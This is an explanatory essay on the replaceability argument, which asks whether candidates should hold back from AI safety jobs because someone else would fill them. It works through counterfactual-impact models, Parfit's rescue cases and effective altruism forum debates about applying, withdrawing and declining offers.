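# Should candidates hold back from AI safety jobs because someone else would fill them?

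## What is the replaceability argument, and which decisions does it affect?

The replaceability argument is the claim that a person who takes a job does less good than it seems, because somebody else would have done much of the same work. It began in the ethics of career choice, and it now affects whether people apply for jobs in AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. For example, someone sees a research job at an organisation they admire, assumes that a better person will apply, and decides not to.

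People who advise job seekers often hear this argument. The forum post *Hiring? Avoid the Candidate Bystander Effect*, written for employers with too few applicants, describes a conversation that recurs about once a week. A member of the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good, gives "better fit people will probably apply" as a reason for not applying. Others expect to be only slightly better than the alternative and conclude that their application hardly matters. In *Replaceability v contextualized worthiness*, a coach who works with leaders in the same movement describes clients who wonder, sometimes long after starting a job, whether anyone in the world might do it better. These reports are good evidence that people reason this way, but neither writer counted cases, so we can't tell how common it is.

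Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Replaceability is the degree to which a role would produce the same results if the next candidate in line held it. The usual illustration comes from a 2015 article by Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, titled *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 lives. But if the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job and performed many of those operations. The surgeon's counterfactual impact is therefore below 100 lives. It could be 90 or 5, and most of the disagreement about replaceability is over where real jobs fall in that range.

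In a 2020 podcast interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues), Todd later proposed measuring replaceability by dividing counterfactual impact by visible impact. If allowing for the replacement reduces the 100 lives to 10, the "replaceability factor" is 10%. Arden Koehler, the interviewer, noticed that this scale is reversed, since a completely replaceable person scores zero. The wiki of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has a similar problem. It defines replaceability as the degree to which a role's impact would vary under the next most likely candidate. Read literally, this makes the hardest person to replace the most replaceable.

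Counterfactual impact can also be negative. In 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. With the paramedics' help, the victim would have recovered fully. A candidate who worries about taking a job from someone better is worried about being that bystander. The analogy is loose, because an employer compares candidates before hiring one, whereas nobody selected the bystander.

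### Three points at which a candidate can withhold

Withholding means not applying, withdrawing from a hiring process, or declining an offer, in each case because someone else would fill the role. These decisions come weeks or months apart, though people often discuss them as one. The candidate knows much more when deciding whether to accept an offer than when deciding whether to apply.

Hiring in AI safety usually goes from a form to a work test, interviews, sometimes a trial, and then an offer. At Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who run them, candidates first submit a CV and answer a short set of questions. *Careers at Apollo* then lists a 30-minute screening call, a take-home task of 2 to 2.5 hours, typically three one-hour interviews, and an hour with the leadership. A candidate who completes every stage spends about seven hours, not counting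 the form or preparation. METR, which measures what AI systems can do autonomously, may add an in-person trial of about two days, and it generally pays candidates for work tests and trials, according to METR's *Careers*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, then gives them one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, according to AISI's *Careers*.

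Candidates can first hold back when deciding whether to apply. The forum post *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* estimates that an initial application takes 30 to 120 minutes. At this point, candidates have the job advert and their own opinion of their abilities. They do not know who else will apply, how the employer would rank them, or whether the employer will find anyone suitable. Deciding not to apply based on one's own estimate of one's fit is called self-screening. Someone who self-screens because of replaceability must also estimate the abilities of the other applicants.

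A candidate who gets past the first screen can still withdraw. The employer has seen something it liked, which is some evidence of fit, though often weak. Apollo Research gives no feedback on CVs or screening calls, so at those stages an invitation to continue may be all that a candidate learns. Many other candidates may also remain. *Hiring Associate*, a job advert from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives "getting a work test out to fifty candidates" as an example duty. Each of those fifty would know that they beat the people who were cut, but almost nothing about the other forty-nine. Each stage also takes more effort than the last, so *Don’t think, just apply! (usually)* advises thinking hard only before long work tests and when considering offers.

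By the time a candidate has an offer, the employer has compared the applicants and ranked this one first. It may also know whom it would hire if the candidate declined. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, another forum post, suggests that people unsure about applying or accepting should talk to the hiring manager about their likely counterfactual impact, and predicts that asking will not usually hurt their chances. The manager can answer only in general terms before the applications are in, but can discuss a particular runner-up after the final interviews.

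Declining an offer also has a more certain effect than not applying. It changes who does the job, or whether anyone does, whereas not applying does so only if the candidate would have been hired. Candidates have little idea whether they would be when deciding whether to apply.

### Comparing the two outcomes

Once there is an offer and a runner-up, four quantities describe the choice. Let q1 and q2 be the value that the candidate and the runner-up, respectively, would produce in the role. Let o1 and o2 be the values of their outside options. A person's outside option is what they would do without the job, and its value is the good or harm that would result.

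If the candidate takes the job, the runner-up falls back on their outside option, and the total is q1 + o2. If the runner-up takes it, the total is q2 + o1. Taking the job is therefore better when

q1 − q2 > o1 − o2

The candidate's advantage over the runner-up has to be larger inside the role than outside it. The numbers below are invented, and the units do not matter.

| Case | Total if the candidate accepts | Total if the candidate declines | Better choice |
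|---|---|---|---|
| q1 = 10, q2 = 8, o1 = 5, o2 = 4 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 8 + 5 = 13 | Accept |
| The same, but o2 = 1 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 8 + 5 = 13 | Decline |
| o2 = 1, and the employer would hire nobody else | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Accept |

In all three rows, the candidate is better at the job than the runner-up by the same margin, but the right answer changes. The first two rows differ only in what the runner-up would do if rejected. If the runner-up would move to another useful post (o2 = 4), the candidate can take the job. If the runner-up would drift out of the field (o2 = 1), it is better for the candidate to let them have the job, provided the candidate has something valuable to do elsewhere.

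A cruder version of the argument leaves out o2. It credits the candidate with the difference between the two people in the role, here 10 − 8 = 2, compares that with the outside option of 5, and recommends declining. In the first row, that recommendation is wrong only because it omits o2, which is 4. The philosopher William MacAskill, another founder of 80,000 Hours, published a calculation of this form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who would save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Her replacement would save nine, so he calculates that Sophie makes a difference of one. He adds in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than this. The figure of one is right if the replacement would otherwise have done nothing of value.

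That assumption is doubtful in AI safety, because the runner-up has just tried to get an AI safety job and may well get another. Todd made the general point to Koehler and colleagues that when someone takes a job altruistic people compete for, one of the others is freed to do something else useful. Koehler objected that if organisations can absorb only so many people, the freed person may not find another good role. Todd agreed that this would make the first candidate more replaceable, but said the freed person could at least earn to give (take better-paid work in order to donate more). They disagreed, in effect, about the size of o2. If Koehler's worry is right, more real cases look like the second row.

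The inequality can also be written as q1 − o1 > q2 − o2. In this form, the job should go to the person whose value in the role exceeds the value of their own alternative by more. Economists call this comparative advantage, and 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that people in a community with shared aims use it when choosing between jobs. A candidate can therefore be right to take a job that the runner-up would do slightly better. Suppose q1 = 8 and q2 = 9, but the candidate has a weak alternative (o1 = 2) and the runner-up has a strong one (o2 = 6). The total value is 8 + 6 = 14 if the candidate accepts and 9 + 2 = 11 if they decline.

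The third row of the table covers the possibility that the employer would hire nobody else. The runner-up then does the same thing whatever the candidate decides, o2 appears on both sides, and the test becomes q1 against o1. A candidate will seldom be sure which situation they are in. If p is the chance that declining would lead the employer to hire the runner-up, the expected gain from accepting is

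q1 − o1 − p(q2 − o2)

With the numbers from the second row, this comes to 5 − 7p, so accepting is better when p is below about 71%. A candidate who should step aside if a replacement were certain may therefore be wrong to do so when one is only probable. Some employers hire everyone who meets their standard, as Kuhn pointed out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, and for them p is close to zero.

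The outside options are harder to value than they look. If the candidate's alternative is another sought-after job, someone else would have filled that one too, so o1 should include only the difference the candidate makes there, plus the value of what the displaced person does instead. The same applies to o2. This chain can in principle continue through several jobs and people, so a candidate will have to stop after a step or two and guess the rest.

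### How 80,000 Hours changed its view

80,000 Hours did more than anyone to spread the argument, at first in something close to its crude form. *Just what is making a difference*, an early post that the organisation now marks as out of date, argued that careers with an ethical reputation are so competitive that the next applicant would be nearly as good. For anyone without special talents, it concluded, the difference made by taking such a career is "almost zero". Another of its posts, *The replaceability effect*, applied the same reasoning to harmful work. It argued that someone else would do the investment banking anyway, so a banker who gave away half their pay would add a lot of good and only a little harm. The post mentioned the banker's outside option and the chain of people who push one another into different jobs, but set the chain aside on the ground that its effects would be small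 in such a competitive industry.

Todd's 2015 article kept the surgeon example and the basic argument, but disputed two conclusions people had drawn from it, that they could ignore the harm they do in a bad job and the good they do at an effective nonprofit. The argument shows only that counterfactual impact is smaller than visible impact. If it is half as large, a job that visibly does a great deal of good or harm still makes a large difference. Todd then gave three reasons to doubt that the reduction is usually drastic. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary (a low p). The first choice may be much better than the second (a wide gap between q1 and q2). And the person who would otherwise have taken the job is free to work somewhere else (o2).

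The article also explains why 80,000 Hours presented the simple version. Readers were judging careers only by their visible good, and 80,000 Hours wanted to correct that. The full consequences of thinking about counterfactuals were hard to explain, so it occasionally presented a version that was stronger in theory and sometimes misleading in practice. By 2015 Todd thought it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea. Todd apologised for that and for delaying the correction while waiting to write a fuller analysis, and was concerned that some people had been put off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* repeats the concern in its entry for June 2014 to April 2015. Neither page gives a figure for how many people turned down jobs, and it would be hard to produce one.

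Todd instead recommended either investigating the particular case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do without the candidate, or using questions that can be answered more reliably, such as whether the organisation does important work and whether the job suits the candidate. In 2020 Todd guessed that supply and demand in the labour market cut a worker's impact by about half on average, a figure that Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". Todd thought a factor of two was small beside the other uncertainties in choosing a career. That seems right for someone choosing between careers whose value might differ tenfold, but it is less helpful to someone who already has an offer, because the runner-up's work may be worth nearly as much as their own.

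## What is the strongest case for holding back?

The case for holding back is strongest when the runner-up would do the job nearly as well, but would leave the field or take up harmful work if they didn't get it. A candidate who is financially secure and has other useful things to do might then achieve more by not competing. A commenter argued this at length under *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, a post that advises people to apply without much deliberation. Michael Aird, the post's main author, answered the argument point by point.

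### Parfit's rescue cases

The idea behind the comment is decades older. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to imagine a hundred miners in a flooding shaft. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to take their place.

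Someone who divides the credit equally will value staying at 25 lives, a quarter of the hundred, which is more than the ten saved by leaving. Parfit called this the share-of-the-total view. Carter's *Dilemmas* gives a simpler example, in which two friends save 100 lives together and each takes credit for fifty. Parfit rejected this view. On his account, what matters is the difference the choice makes, and 100 people live if the rescuer stays, while 110 live if the rescuer leaves and the fifth person steps in.

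In the notation used above for job offers, q1 and q2 are equal, o1 is 10 and o2 is 0. The rescuer has no advantage on the platform and a large one elsewhere, so leaving is right. Parfit made the case clear by stipulating that the fifth person is certain to step in, does the job equally well, and has nothing else to do. Real runners-up may meet none of these conditions. In another of his cases there is no fifth person, and the alternative is to save fifty people alone. Here the same reasoning supports staying, because leaving would let a hundred people die in order to save fifty. Dividing the credit would wrongly favour leaving, because the rescuer's share of the hundred is only 25.

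On Parfit's later view, belonging to a team that does a great deal of good is no reason in itself to take a job. In 1984 he held that an act can be right or wrong because of what a set of acts does together, even if the single act changes nothing. A candidate could use that claim to defend joining a team that would do the same good without them. But Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, and wrote that we never need to appeal to such joint effects.

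A puzzle remains when all the rescuers have good alternatives. Suppose four people can either save 100 lives by all working together or save 50 each by working alone. If each expects the other three to join, each will join, and they will save 100 people when they could have saved 200 by working separately. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* suggests that if one person stays away, the others presumably will too, so that person's absence leads to 200 rescues. This works only if the others find out in time to change their plans, and job candidates seldom know what their rivals have decided.

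### The secure candidate and the insecure runner-up

In the commenter's version of Parfit's example, the fifth rescuer's alternative was worse than doing nothing. The commenter had done charitable work for about 12 years without losing motivation, had some financial security and health insurance, and did not plan to have children. Many of their friends had left effective altruism, or taken years off from it, because they needed money. The commenter thought perhaps half of these friends were cleverer or better suited to various jobs.

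The commenter concluded from this that the worst result of applying would be an offer. Accepting it would leave roughly one other person without the job. That person would probably need the salary and the like-minded colleagues more than the commenter did, and so would be more likely to give up on altruistic work altogether. The commenter feared a worse outcome in AI safety, because people with the skills for safety research can often find work on AI capabilities, making AI systems more powerful. Someone who had run out of savings might take such a job to pay the bills.

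The commenter also worried that, because interviews are said to be unreliable, the winner might be worse than the person they beat. Even if the employer chose correctly, the winner might be only about 5% better, which would make their contribution small. If an employer ranked the commenter near the top of such a strong field, the commenter would assume it was a fluke.

The commenter concluded that people should not apply if they are unusually likely to stay motivated and do something valuable without the job, and that everyone else should. They made an exception for operations staff, managers and chief executives, who let an organisation employ more people and so probably create more jobs than they fill. For the same reason, the commenter was enthusiastic about founding charities.

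Drescher (2020) gave a very similar account in May 2026 in *Dawn Drescher's Quick takes*, a running page of short posts. Drescher had avoided nearly all jobs in effective altruism for 12 years, partly from fear of displacing the best candidate, who might then drift into mainstream work or AI capabilities. Drescher had also earned to give for years without losing motivation, and thought it wise to use that ability. The two accounts are so alike that one person may have written both, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence that the view is common.

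This argument is harder to answer than the crude one because it takes into account o2, the good that the displaced person would do elsewhere. The reply that they are free to do such good disputes the commenter's estimate of o2 but doesn't refute the argument.

### How much harm the argument needs

Even a small risk that the runner-up would turn to harmful work can make declining the better choice. In the example from the previous section, the candidate would produce 10 in the role and 5 outside it, while the runner-up would produce 8 in the role and 4 outside it. Suppose there is also some chance, r, that losing this job would lead the runner-up to join a capabilities team, where their work would have a value of −20. The runner-up's outside option is then worth 4 − 24r on average. The expected total is 14 − 24r if the candidate accepts and 13 if the candidate declines, so declining is better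 once r exceeds 1/24, or about 4%.

A chance of 4% may look too small to worry about, but Parfit counted ignoring small chances among his five mistakes, since a small chance of a large effect can matter a great deal. The weakness of the calculation is the figure of −20, which is invented like the rest. The threshold moves a long way as it changes:

| Value of the runner-up's work on a capabilities team | Chance of it above which declining is better |
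|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| −5 | 11% |
| −20 | 4% |
| −100 | 1% |

To justify declining the job, someone who thinks capabilities work is merely useless needs to believe that at least one runner-up in four would end up doing it, while someone who thinks it is very harmful needs to believe this of only one in a hundred. People who agree about everything else in the example could therefore disagree about whether to accept. The commenter didn't estimate how harmful capabilities work is or how many runners-up would end up doing it.

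The figure in the first column has to be counterfactual. If safety researchers are replaceable, capabilities researchers may be too, and an AI company that failed to recruit the runner-up might hire someone almost as good. If the runner-up's work would do 20 units of harm but a substitute's would have done 18, the value to use is −2, and the threshold rises to about 17%. A person can't consistently treat safety jobs as easy to fill and capabilities jobs as impossible to fill without a reason. There might be one, because 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that skilled roles often stay empty when someone turns them down, and a scarce engineer could be hard to replace in either kind of job.

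Similarly, r is only the amount by which losing this job raises the runner-up's chance of moving to a capabilities team. A runner-up who got the safety job might still make that move a few years later, perhaps with better contacts. If the chance is 10% without the job and 7% with it, r is three percentage points, which in the example is too small to justify declining.

The result also depends on how much better the candidate is than the runner-up. If the candidate is only 5% better, q2 is 9.5, and declining is better even without any risk of capabilities work, with a total of 14.5 against 14 for accepting. If q2 is 6, accepting is better until r reaches 12.5%. The narrow margin that the commenter worries about can therefore be enough reason to decline when the candidate has a better alternative than the runner-up.

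Unreliable selection reduces the top-ranked candidate's expected advantage over the runner-up, but does not by itself make it negative. If the process is at all informative, the person ranked first is still more likely than not to be the better of the two. To conclude that they were probably worse, that person would need private evidence against themselves, such as a weakness that the tests missed. Doubts about their chances before applying are weaker evidence than that.

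### Aird's replies

Aird thought the whole approach was not a useful way of looking at the situation, partly because the expected difference in fit between an employer's first and second choices can often be quite large. The commenter, who had experience hiring for two roles, replied that the ranking was clear for one of them, and the employer made offers to both of the top two candidates. For the other role, two or three candidates tied. Two seemed more pleasant to work with, but the offer went to one with stronger technical skills, and the commenter had no idea whether that was the right choice. Two hiring rounds are too few to show which pattern is typical, but they do show that close finishes happen.

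Aird also said that runners-up usually have other options. They quite often receive another offer at about the same time, probably for a job that suits them better, and employers sometimes recommend them elsewhere. The commenter thought this reduced the worst risks but was still weak protection, since most employers can't do much for the people they reject.

Aird, who has served on several hiring committees, was describing people who nearly got a job, while the commenter was describing friends who had left the movement and may never have been runners-up. Aird's observations are more relevant because the argument is about the runner-up, but they don't resolve the worry. If the runner-up takes another job, someone else misses out on that one and has to look elsewhere, and so on. When the number of jobs is fixed, someone eventually goes without. That person may well resemble the commenter's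 friends, though they are also less likely than the runner-up to be someone a leading capabilities team would hire.

Aird also argued that the number of jobs is often not fixed. Organisations fairly often hire nobody if no applicant is good enough, or hire an extra person if one more applicant is, and Aird had seen both. The commenter called this a strong reason to apply but did not fully trust it, because an organisation might have the money for another person but nobody to manage them, or might stop looking once it had reached its hiring target. The commenter guessed that a successful applicant to an employer without a fixed number of jobs would displace 0.5 or 0.2 of a person instead of a whole one.

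That concession weakens the argument more than the commenter allowed. In the example with a harm of −20, if the chance of displacing the runner-up is 50%, the chance of capabilities work has to exceed 25% before declining is better. If the chance of displacement is 20%, the threshold rises to 87.5%. A candidate who accepts the commenter's estimates should apply to any employer that hires everyone above a certain standard. Drescher eventually reached this conclusion and listed such employers among the places worth applying to.

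Aird replied that interviews are normally one of several steps in selecting candidates, and that the whole process is more reliable than guesswork. The commenter found this reassuring and added that most employers in effective altruism had better procedures than the one the commenter had used.

Finally, Aird questioned the line between jobs that create capacity and jobs that use it up. A researcher can also make it easier for newcomers to contribute, by explaining difficult results clearly or working out which questions are worth asking. The commenter agreed, but thought that research jobs attracted more applicants than operations jobs, so someone else would probably create the same benefit. This reply is correct, but it also limits the original exception, because the next operations manager in line would make room for other staff too. The candidate's contribution is the capacity that would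 be missing if they stayed away, which is large only when the role would stay empty or go to someone much worse.

The commenter still disagreed on two points. Before committing five to ten years to a job, they wanted more than an assurance that precautions made a very bad outcome unlikely, and they thought better alternatives existed. They also doubted that people could apply widely and leave the moral question until they had an offer. After 20 or more applications, they argued, it would take unusual strength of mind to turn down an exciting, prestigious job because someone else might be better.

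This last point is the best reason for not applying. Suppose that accepting an offer would produce a gain of 1 in half of all cases and a loss of 3 in the other half, depending on the runner-up. Someone who could learn which case they were in, and would decline in the bad one, should apply, because an offer would produce an average gain of 0.5. If they would accept regardless, they can expect an average loss of 1, and not applying lets them avoid a decision they expect to get wrong. This makes sense only if they really couldn't decline, and Aird's advice assumes that people can.

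### A different rule

The exchange also produced an alternative rule. People who are unusually likely to burn out or run out of money should just apply, and so, probably, should people at average risk. Those who can imagine turning down an excellent offer because they disagree with the employer's assessment can apply a little more freely than they otherwise would. When choosing among opportunities, a person should then give each one a weight:

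| Opportunity | Weight |
|---|---|
| An unusual, high-impact project that nobody else would take up for a long time | 1000 |
| A neglected role, for instance one that needs a rare mix of skills or is at a little-known new organisation | 100 |
| A role that creates capacity for other people | 10 |
| Any other role | 1 |

Under the earlier rule, secure people should not apply. The new rule is considerably weaker because it gives ordinary jobs a low priority but does not forbid them. The weights are guesses, and the four-quantity comparison doesn't support ratios nearly as large. With the runner-up's outside option at 4, the candidate in the example gains 1 by taking a role that the runner-up would certainly fill and 5 by taking one that would stay empty, a factor of five. For the ratio to reach a thousand, the ordinary job would have to be worth almost nothing once the displaced person is counted,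 or the neglected project would have to be far more valuable in itself. The table is therefore more useful as an order of preference than as a set of weights.

The strongest premise is that a candidate should weigh the runner-up's prospects as well as their own security. An employer may know little about either applicant's savings or commitment, so a candidate can have relevant information that the employer lacks. Some contests are also plausibly close. The doubtful premises are that the employer would certainly hire someone else and that the displaced applicant would probably do badly.

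Drescher later came to doubt the second of these, finding it "a strange convergence of mildly contradictory traits" for somebody to be the better candidate and yet lose their motivation more easily. That is persuasive for roles in which doing the job well depends largely on commitment. It is less persuasive for technical roles, because AI companies most want to hire the most capable engineers, and a strong candidate short of money will have lucrative offers. Drescher also noticed a risk of drift on the other side of the comparison, an inclination to leave large-scale work for something like therapy. A candidate who assumes that everyone else will drift but they won't is likely to overestimate o1.

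Drescher had also heard from hiring managers that some applicants lie about their qualifications. Such people are probably rare, and the managers had caught the ones they knew about, but a candidate who withdraws can't assume that the replacement will be honest. Drescher also came to see that it was a mistake to compare an ordinary application with decades of polished work by Carl Shulman, a renowned researcher, because there are not enough people like Shulman to fill every post. The coach who wrote *Replaceability v contextualized worthiness* sees the same mistake in clients, and complains that the thought experiment sets "an absurdly high bar for action". The coach has them look at more evidence from their actual situation.

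### Too many good candidates

Another reason to hold back is that the job may already attract qualified applicants. The 2020 forum post on replaceability concerns describes a pessimistic and an optimistic perspective on jobs in effective altruism. In the pessimistic view, a very large share of committed people want these jobs and many of them are talented. If an average Princeton graduate could do the work, the role will have qualified applicants and should probably go to one of them. In the optimistic view, anyone with a chance of being the best should apply, because performance varies enormously, organisations are slow to dismiss people who do badly, and candidates are poor judges of their own ability.

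Some evidence supported the pessimistic view. An estimate at the time put the number of highly engaged effective altruists at 2,000 to 3,000. In a survey of the movement, 688 people said they wanted a career in one of its nonprofits, 353 said they had applied for a job at one of its organisations, and 207 said they already worked at one. The post also quoted another person's forum thread about a failed job search. That writer knew several people from the top 5% of demanding courses, with impressive records outside them, who had applied for five or more positions and received no offers. The writer also recalled being seriously encouraged by more than one person to apply to be chief operating officer of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, a job that went to someone who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

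The main harms in this argument fall on the candidates, who may spend important early years preparing for jobs they won't get and may feel that the movement misled them. Those are good reasons to avoid building a whole career plan around a few employers, but weaker reasons to withhold a single application, since an applicant with little chance of getting the job also has little chance of displacing anyone. In line with this reading, the post recommended earning to give, where most of the donations would not otherwise be made, and work that others were less willing to take on, such as founding organisations.

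In a survey of about 25 organisations, however, employers rated themselves 2.8 out of 4 for being held back by a lack of talent and 1.5 for a lack of money. Both sides could be right if there were many applicants but the organisations considered few of them good enough. If a strong candidate then stepped aside, some roles would stay empty and the argument for holding back would fail. These figures are from 2020 or earlier and cover all of effective altruism, not just AI safety.

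### When candidates have different priorities

Another argument, also from 2020, is that the people displaced when a candidate takes a job may go on to work on problems that the candidate considers unimportant. They displace others in turn, until someone fills a role that would have stayed empty or earns money to donate. The usual reply to the crude argument counts all the good done along this chain, so it may count work that the candidate thinks matters little.

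Such a candidate should discount other people's work. If the candidate values the runner-up's alternative at a fraction d of what the runner-up thinks it is worth, accepting gives 10 + 4d in the basic example and declining gives 13, so accepting is better only if d is above 0.75. The discount should usually grow further down the chain, because each new person is less likely to share the candidate's outlook. But if 10% of the community shares the candidate's top priority, d should not fall much below 0.1 while the chain stays inside the community.

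It may therefore be better to leave a role to people with different priorities and do something that directly serves one's own, such as earning to give or filling a position that would otherwise stay vacant. The argument is weakest for technical safety jobs, where most of the other applicants presumably want to reduce the risks from AI too. It is strongest for jobs that serve several causes, such as raising funds for many charities or recruiting people to the movement. A candidate who cares mainly about AI and takes such a job from someone who cares mainly about farm animals may largely be freeing that person to work on farm animals.

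The argument for holding back does not apply to candidates who would do the job much better than the person who would otherwise be hired, who want the experience, who share the community's average priorities, or who think work across causes is the most valuable. Grantmaking complicates the argument because the priorities of whoever gets the job may affect where the money goes. By the candidate's own standards, q2 could then be much lower than q1, and leaving the role to someone else would lose a lot of value. Taken to its extreme, the reasoning suggests that candidates should apply to the organisations they support least, to push the staff towards better causes. The argument's author rejected this because it would mean deceiving the employer and probably wouldn't be the most effective option anyway.

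## Why apply and let the employer judge?

The usual advice to people who are unsure about a job is to apply and let the employer decide. People who give this advice can accept that replaceability matters and still argue that a candidate filling in the first application form is badly placed to assess it, and loses little by finding out more.

### What the advice recommends

In *Don’t think, just apply! (usually)* (April 2022), Michael Aird and Akash Wasil observe that people often spend as long deciding whether to apply as the first form would take to complete. They suggest applying for about 20 opportunities a year when looking for work, and about five even when planning to stay where they are. Aird based these figures mostly on personal practice and calls them "pretty made up", but is confident in the general approach of deciding quickly.

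Their main reason is that candidates are bad at predicting which jobs they will get. In 2019 Aird applied for about 20 varied roles and received two offers, both for jobs that had seemed a poor match but turned out to be ones Aird was happy to accept. One organisation made its offer only after deciding to change the role to suit Aird. Some organisations that had quickly rejected Aird later asked Aird to apply for more senior roles.

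A recruiter at Open Philanthropy who had worked on many hiring rounds agreed in a comment under the post. People who reach the final stage often tell the recruiter that they hadn't thought they were a strong fit and applied only because a friend told them to. These stories show that self-screening would have excluded some good candidates, but not how often that happens, because the recruiter doesn't hear from people who followed the same advice and were rejected earlier.

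Aird also guesses that employers would be glad to hear from anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and at least a 10% chance of accepting an offer. If those chances are independent, someone who just meets both minimums has a 0.2% chance of becoming a great hire, so an employer would need to consider about 500 such people to make one great hire. That could be worthwhile if great hires are very valuable and the employer can reject weak applications quickly, but not if it already has more applications than it can read properly.

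Vaidehi Agarwalla's *When in doubt, apply* sets a higher bar than Aird's 10%, saying that people should apply for a job only if they have a real interest in it and at least a 25% chance of taking it. Those who meet that standard needn't worry about wasting the employer's time, because an employer that invites them to the next stage has already decided they are worth assessing. The higher bar matters for people worried about replaceability, because a candidate who would accept only if the runner-up turned out to be much weaker might pass Aird's test but fail Agarwalla's.

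Rejected applicants can benefit too. The Open Philanthropy recruiter searches the records of past applicants when helping other organisations fill posts, and has connected several rejected people with jobs elsewhere. One of them joined a think tank and soon afterwards moved to a very influential role in the White House. In a 2018 hiring round, Open Philanthropy gave 12 people a three-month trial and hired four of them, plus one person who skipped the trial after doing outstandingly well on the work tests. It then offered to put some of the strongest applicants who had received no offer in touch with other employers.

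Applicants may also get feedback on their work, though usually not at the beginning. In *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online Team*, a hiring manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism says that people rejected in the first stages are given only a general reason, such as too little relevant experience. Those who complete a work trial get a paragraph or two of feedback on it.

The referrals matter more for replaceability than the feedback. A recruiter can't recommend someone who never applied, and if employers do help the people they narrowly reject, the runner-up's prospects are better than the pessimistic argument assumes. The recruiter didn't report how many people Open Philanthropy rejected for each one who found work this way, so it is hard to know how much better.

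### Applying keeps the choice open

The main argument for applying is that it doesn't commit candidates to accept an offer, and those who get one can decide with better evidence. They will know that the employer ranked them first, and they may be able to learn about the runner-up.

Let V be the good that accepting an offer would do compared with declining it, after counting what happens to the runner-up. V may be positive or negative, and the candidate doesn't know which when deciding whether to apply. Let a be the chance of an offer and c the cost of applying. If the candidate can discover V in time and will accept only when it is positive, applying is worth on average

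a × E[max(V, 0)] − c

Here max(V, 0) means V when V is positive and zero otherwise, and E means the average over all possible cases. The average of max(V, 0) can't be negative. So if applying itself has no downside, it is at least as good as not applying, and it is better if there is any chance that accepting would turn out to be right.

In the earlier example, taking the job is equally likely to produce a gain of 1 or a loss of 3. An offer is therefore worth 0.5 on average to someone who would decline in the bad case. If one unit is a year of useful work, or about 1,800 hours, the offer is worth 900 hours, and a 2% chance of getting one would justify spending up to 18 hours on the application.

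The argument assumes that applying takes little time, that the candidate can decline an offer, and that they learn something useful from the process. If the employer won't discuss the runner-up and the candidate learns little from the ranking, they end up as unsure about taking the job as when they applied. They should then decline, and they will have wasted the time they spent applying.

A commenter on *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* raised a different worry, that every application creates some chance of the employer choosing the applicant over someone more suitable. The commenter still thought that applying was probably the best default for the community as a whole. An employer can soon notice a hire who does badly, whereas nobody finds out about an excellent candidate who never applied. But employers don't see the mistake that troubles most people who hold back, in which the person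 hired does well and someone rejected would have done slightly better.

### Is applying cheap enough?

In *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, Pivotal, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, shows how to check whether an application is worth the time. Its example is an undergraduate who values their time at £20 an hour, needs four hours to apply and has a 2% chance of getting in. The fellowship pays £7,500, against £3,000 from part-time work over the same period, and the student values its other benefits at £8,000. A place is therefore worth £12,500 more than the alternative, and 2% of that is £250. Subtracting £80 for the time and adding £10 for what the student learns by applying leaves an expected gain of £180. The student would break even with about a 0.6% chance of getting in.

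Pivotal's method lets applicants count the good they would do for AI safety among the other benefits, but doesn't subtract the good the runner-up would have done with the place. Someone who thinks fellows are completely replaceable would leave out the AI safety benefit. In the student's case, the result is still positive, at £20, even if that removes the whole £8,000. If accepting would do harm on balance, the calculation no longer supports applying unless the student would turn the place down.

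Another of Pivotal's examples is much closer to breaking even. A professional has a 10% chance of acceptance, would give up £16,000 of income and values their time at £60 an hour. Applying has an expected value of about −£20 if it takes three hours and about £40 if it takes two, so a small error in estimating the time can change whether it is worthwhile. Amber Dawn, a forum user, complains that the time estimates on effective altruism application forms are often far too low, and thinks that anything involving writing from scratch will take at least an hour.

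An applicant who found the low acceptance rate discouraging replied to Pivotal that many people are already sending as many applications as they have the energy for. For them, applying for one position means not applying for another that they might have a better chance of getting. Pivotal answered that what people would otherwise do during the fellowship matters far more, since the fellowship lasts over 100 times as long as the application. Both points are reasonable, but the applicant's is about which jobs to apply for and has little to do with replaceability.

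Candidates also need some idea of their chances, and the overall acceptance rate is a poor guide. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, reported in 2022 that it received about 3,000 applications for a programme with roughly 20 places, a success rate of 0.7%. But it considered only about 300 of the applicants relevant, and their success rate was nearly 7%. The applicant who replied to Pivotal found the same kind of pattern less encouraging, because if a few exceptional people each have a good chance, most of the others must have a chance well below the average.

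### Can the candidate still decline?

The objection that an attractive offer is hard to refuse came up in the argument over whether financially secure people should apply. A different commenter on *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* described a milder problem. They dislike disappointing people, so they might withdraw from a hiring process later than they should, or not until the final stage. Aird replied that employers are quite happy to receive speculative applications, and that even a 75% chance of the applicant dropping out or declining only divides the application's value to the employer by four. The commenter already more or less believed this but still felt reluctant.

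The Open Philanthropy recruiter wrote that people who apply on a whim and pass the first stage may become more interested, because the job feels more real and the employer has given them a positive signal. The recruiter meant this as encouragement, but it also gives the objection some support. It suggests that the hiring process may change how much candidates want the job before they know whether they should take it, which could make it harder for them to judge an offer impartially.

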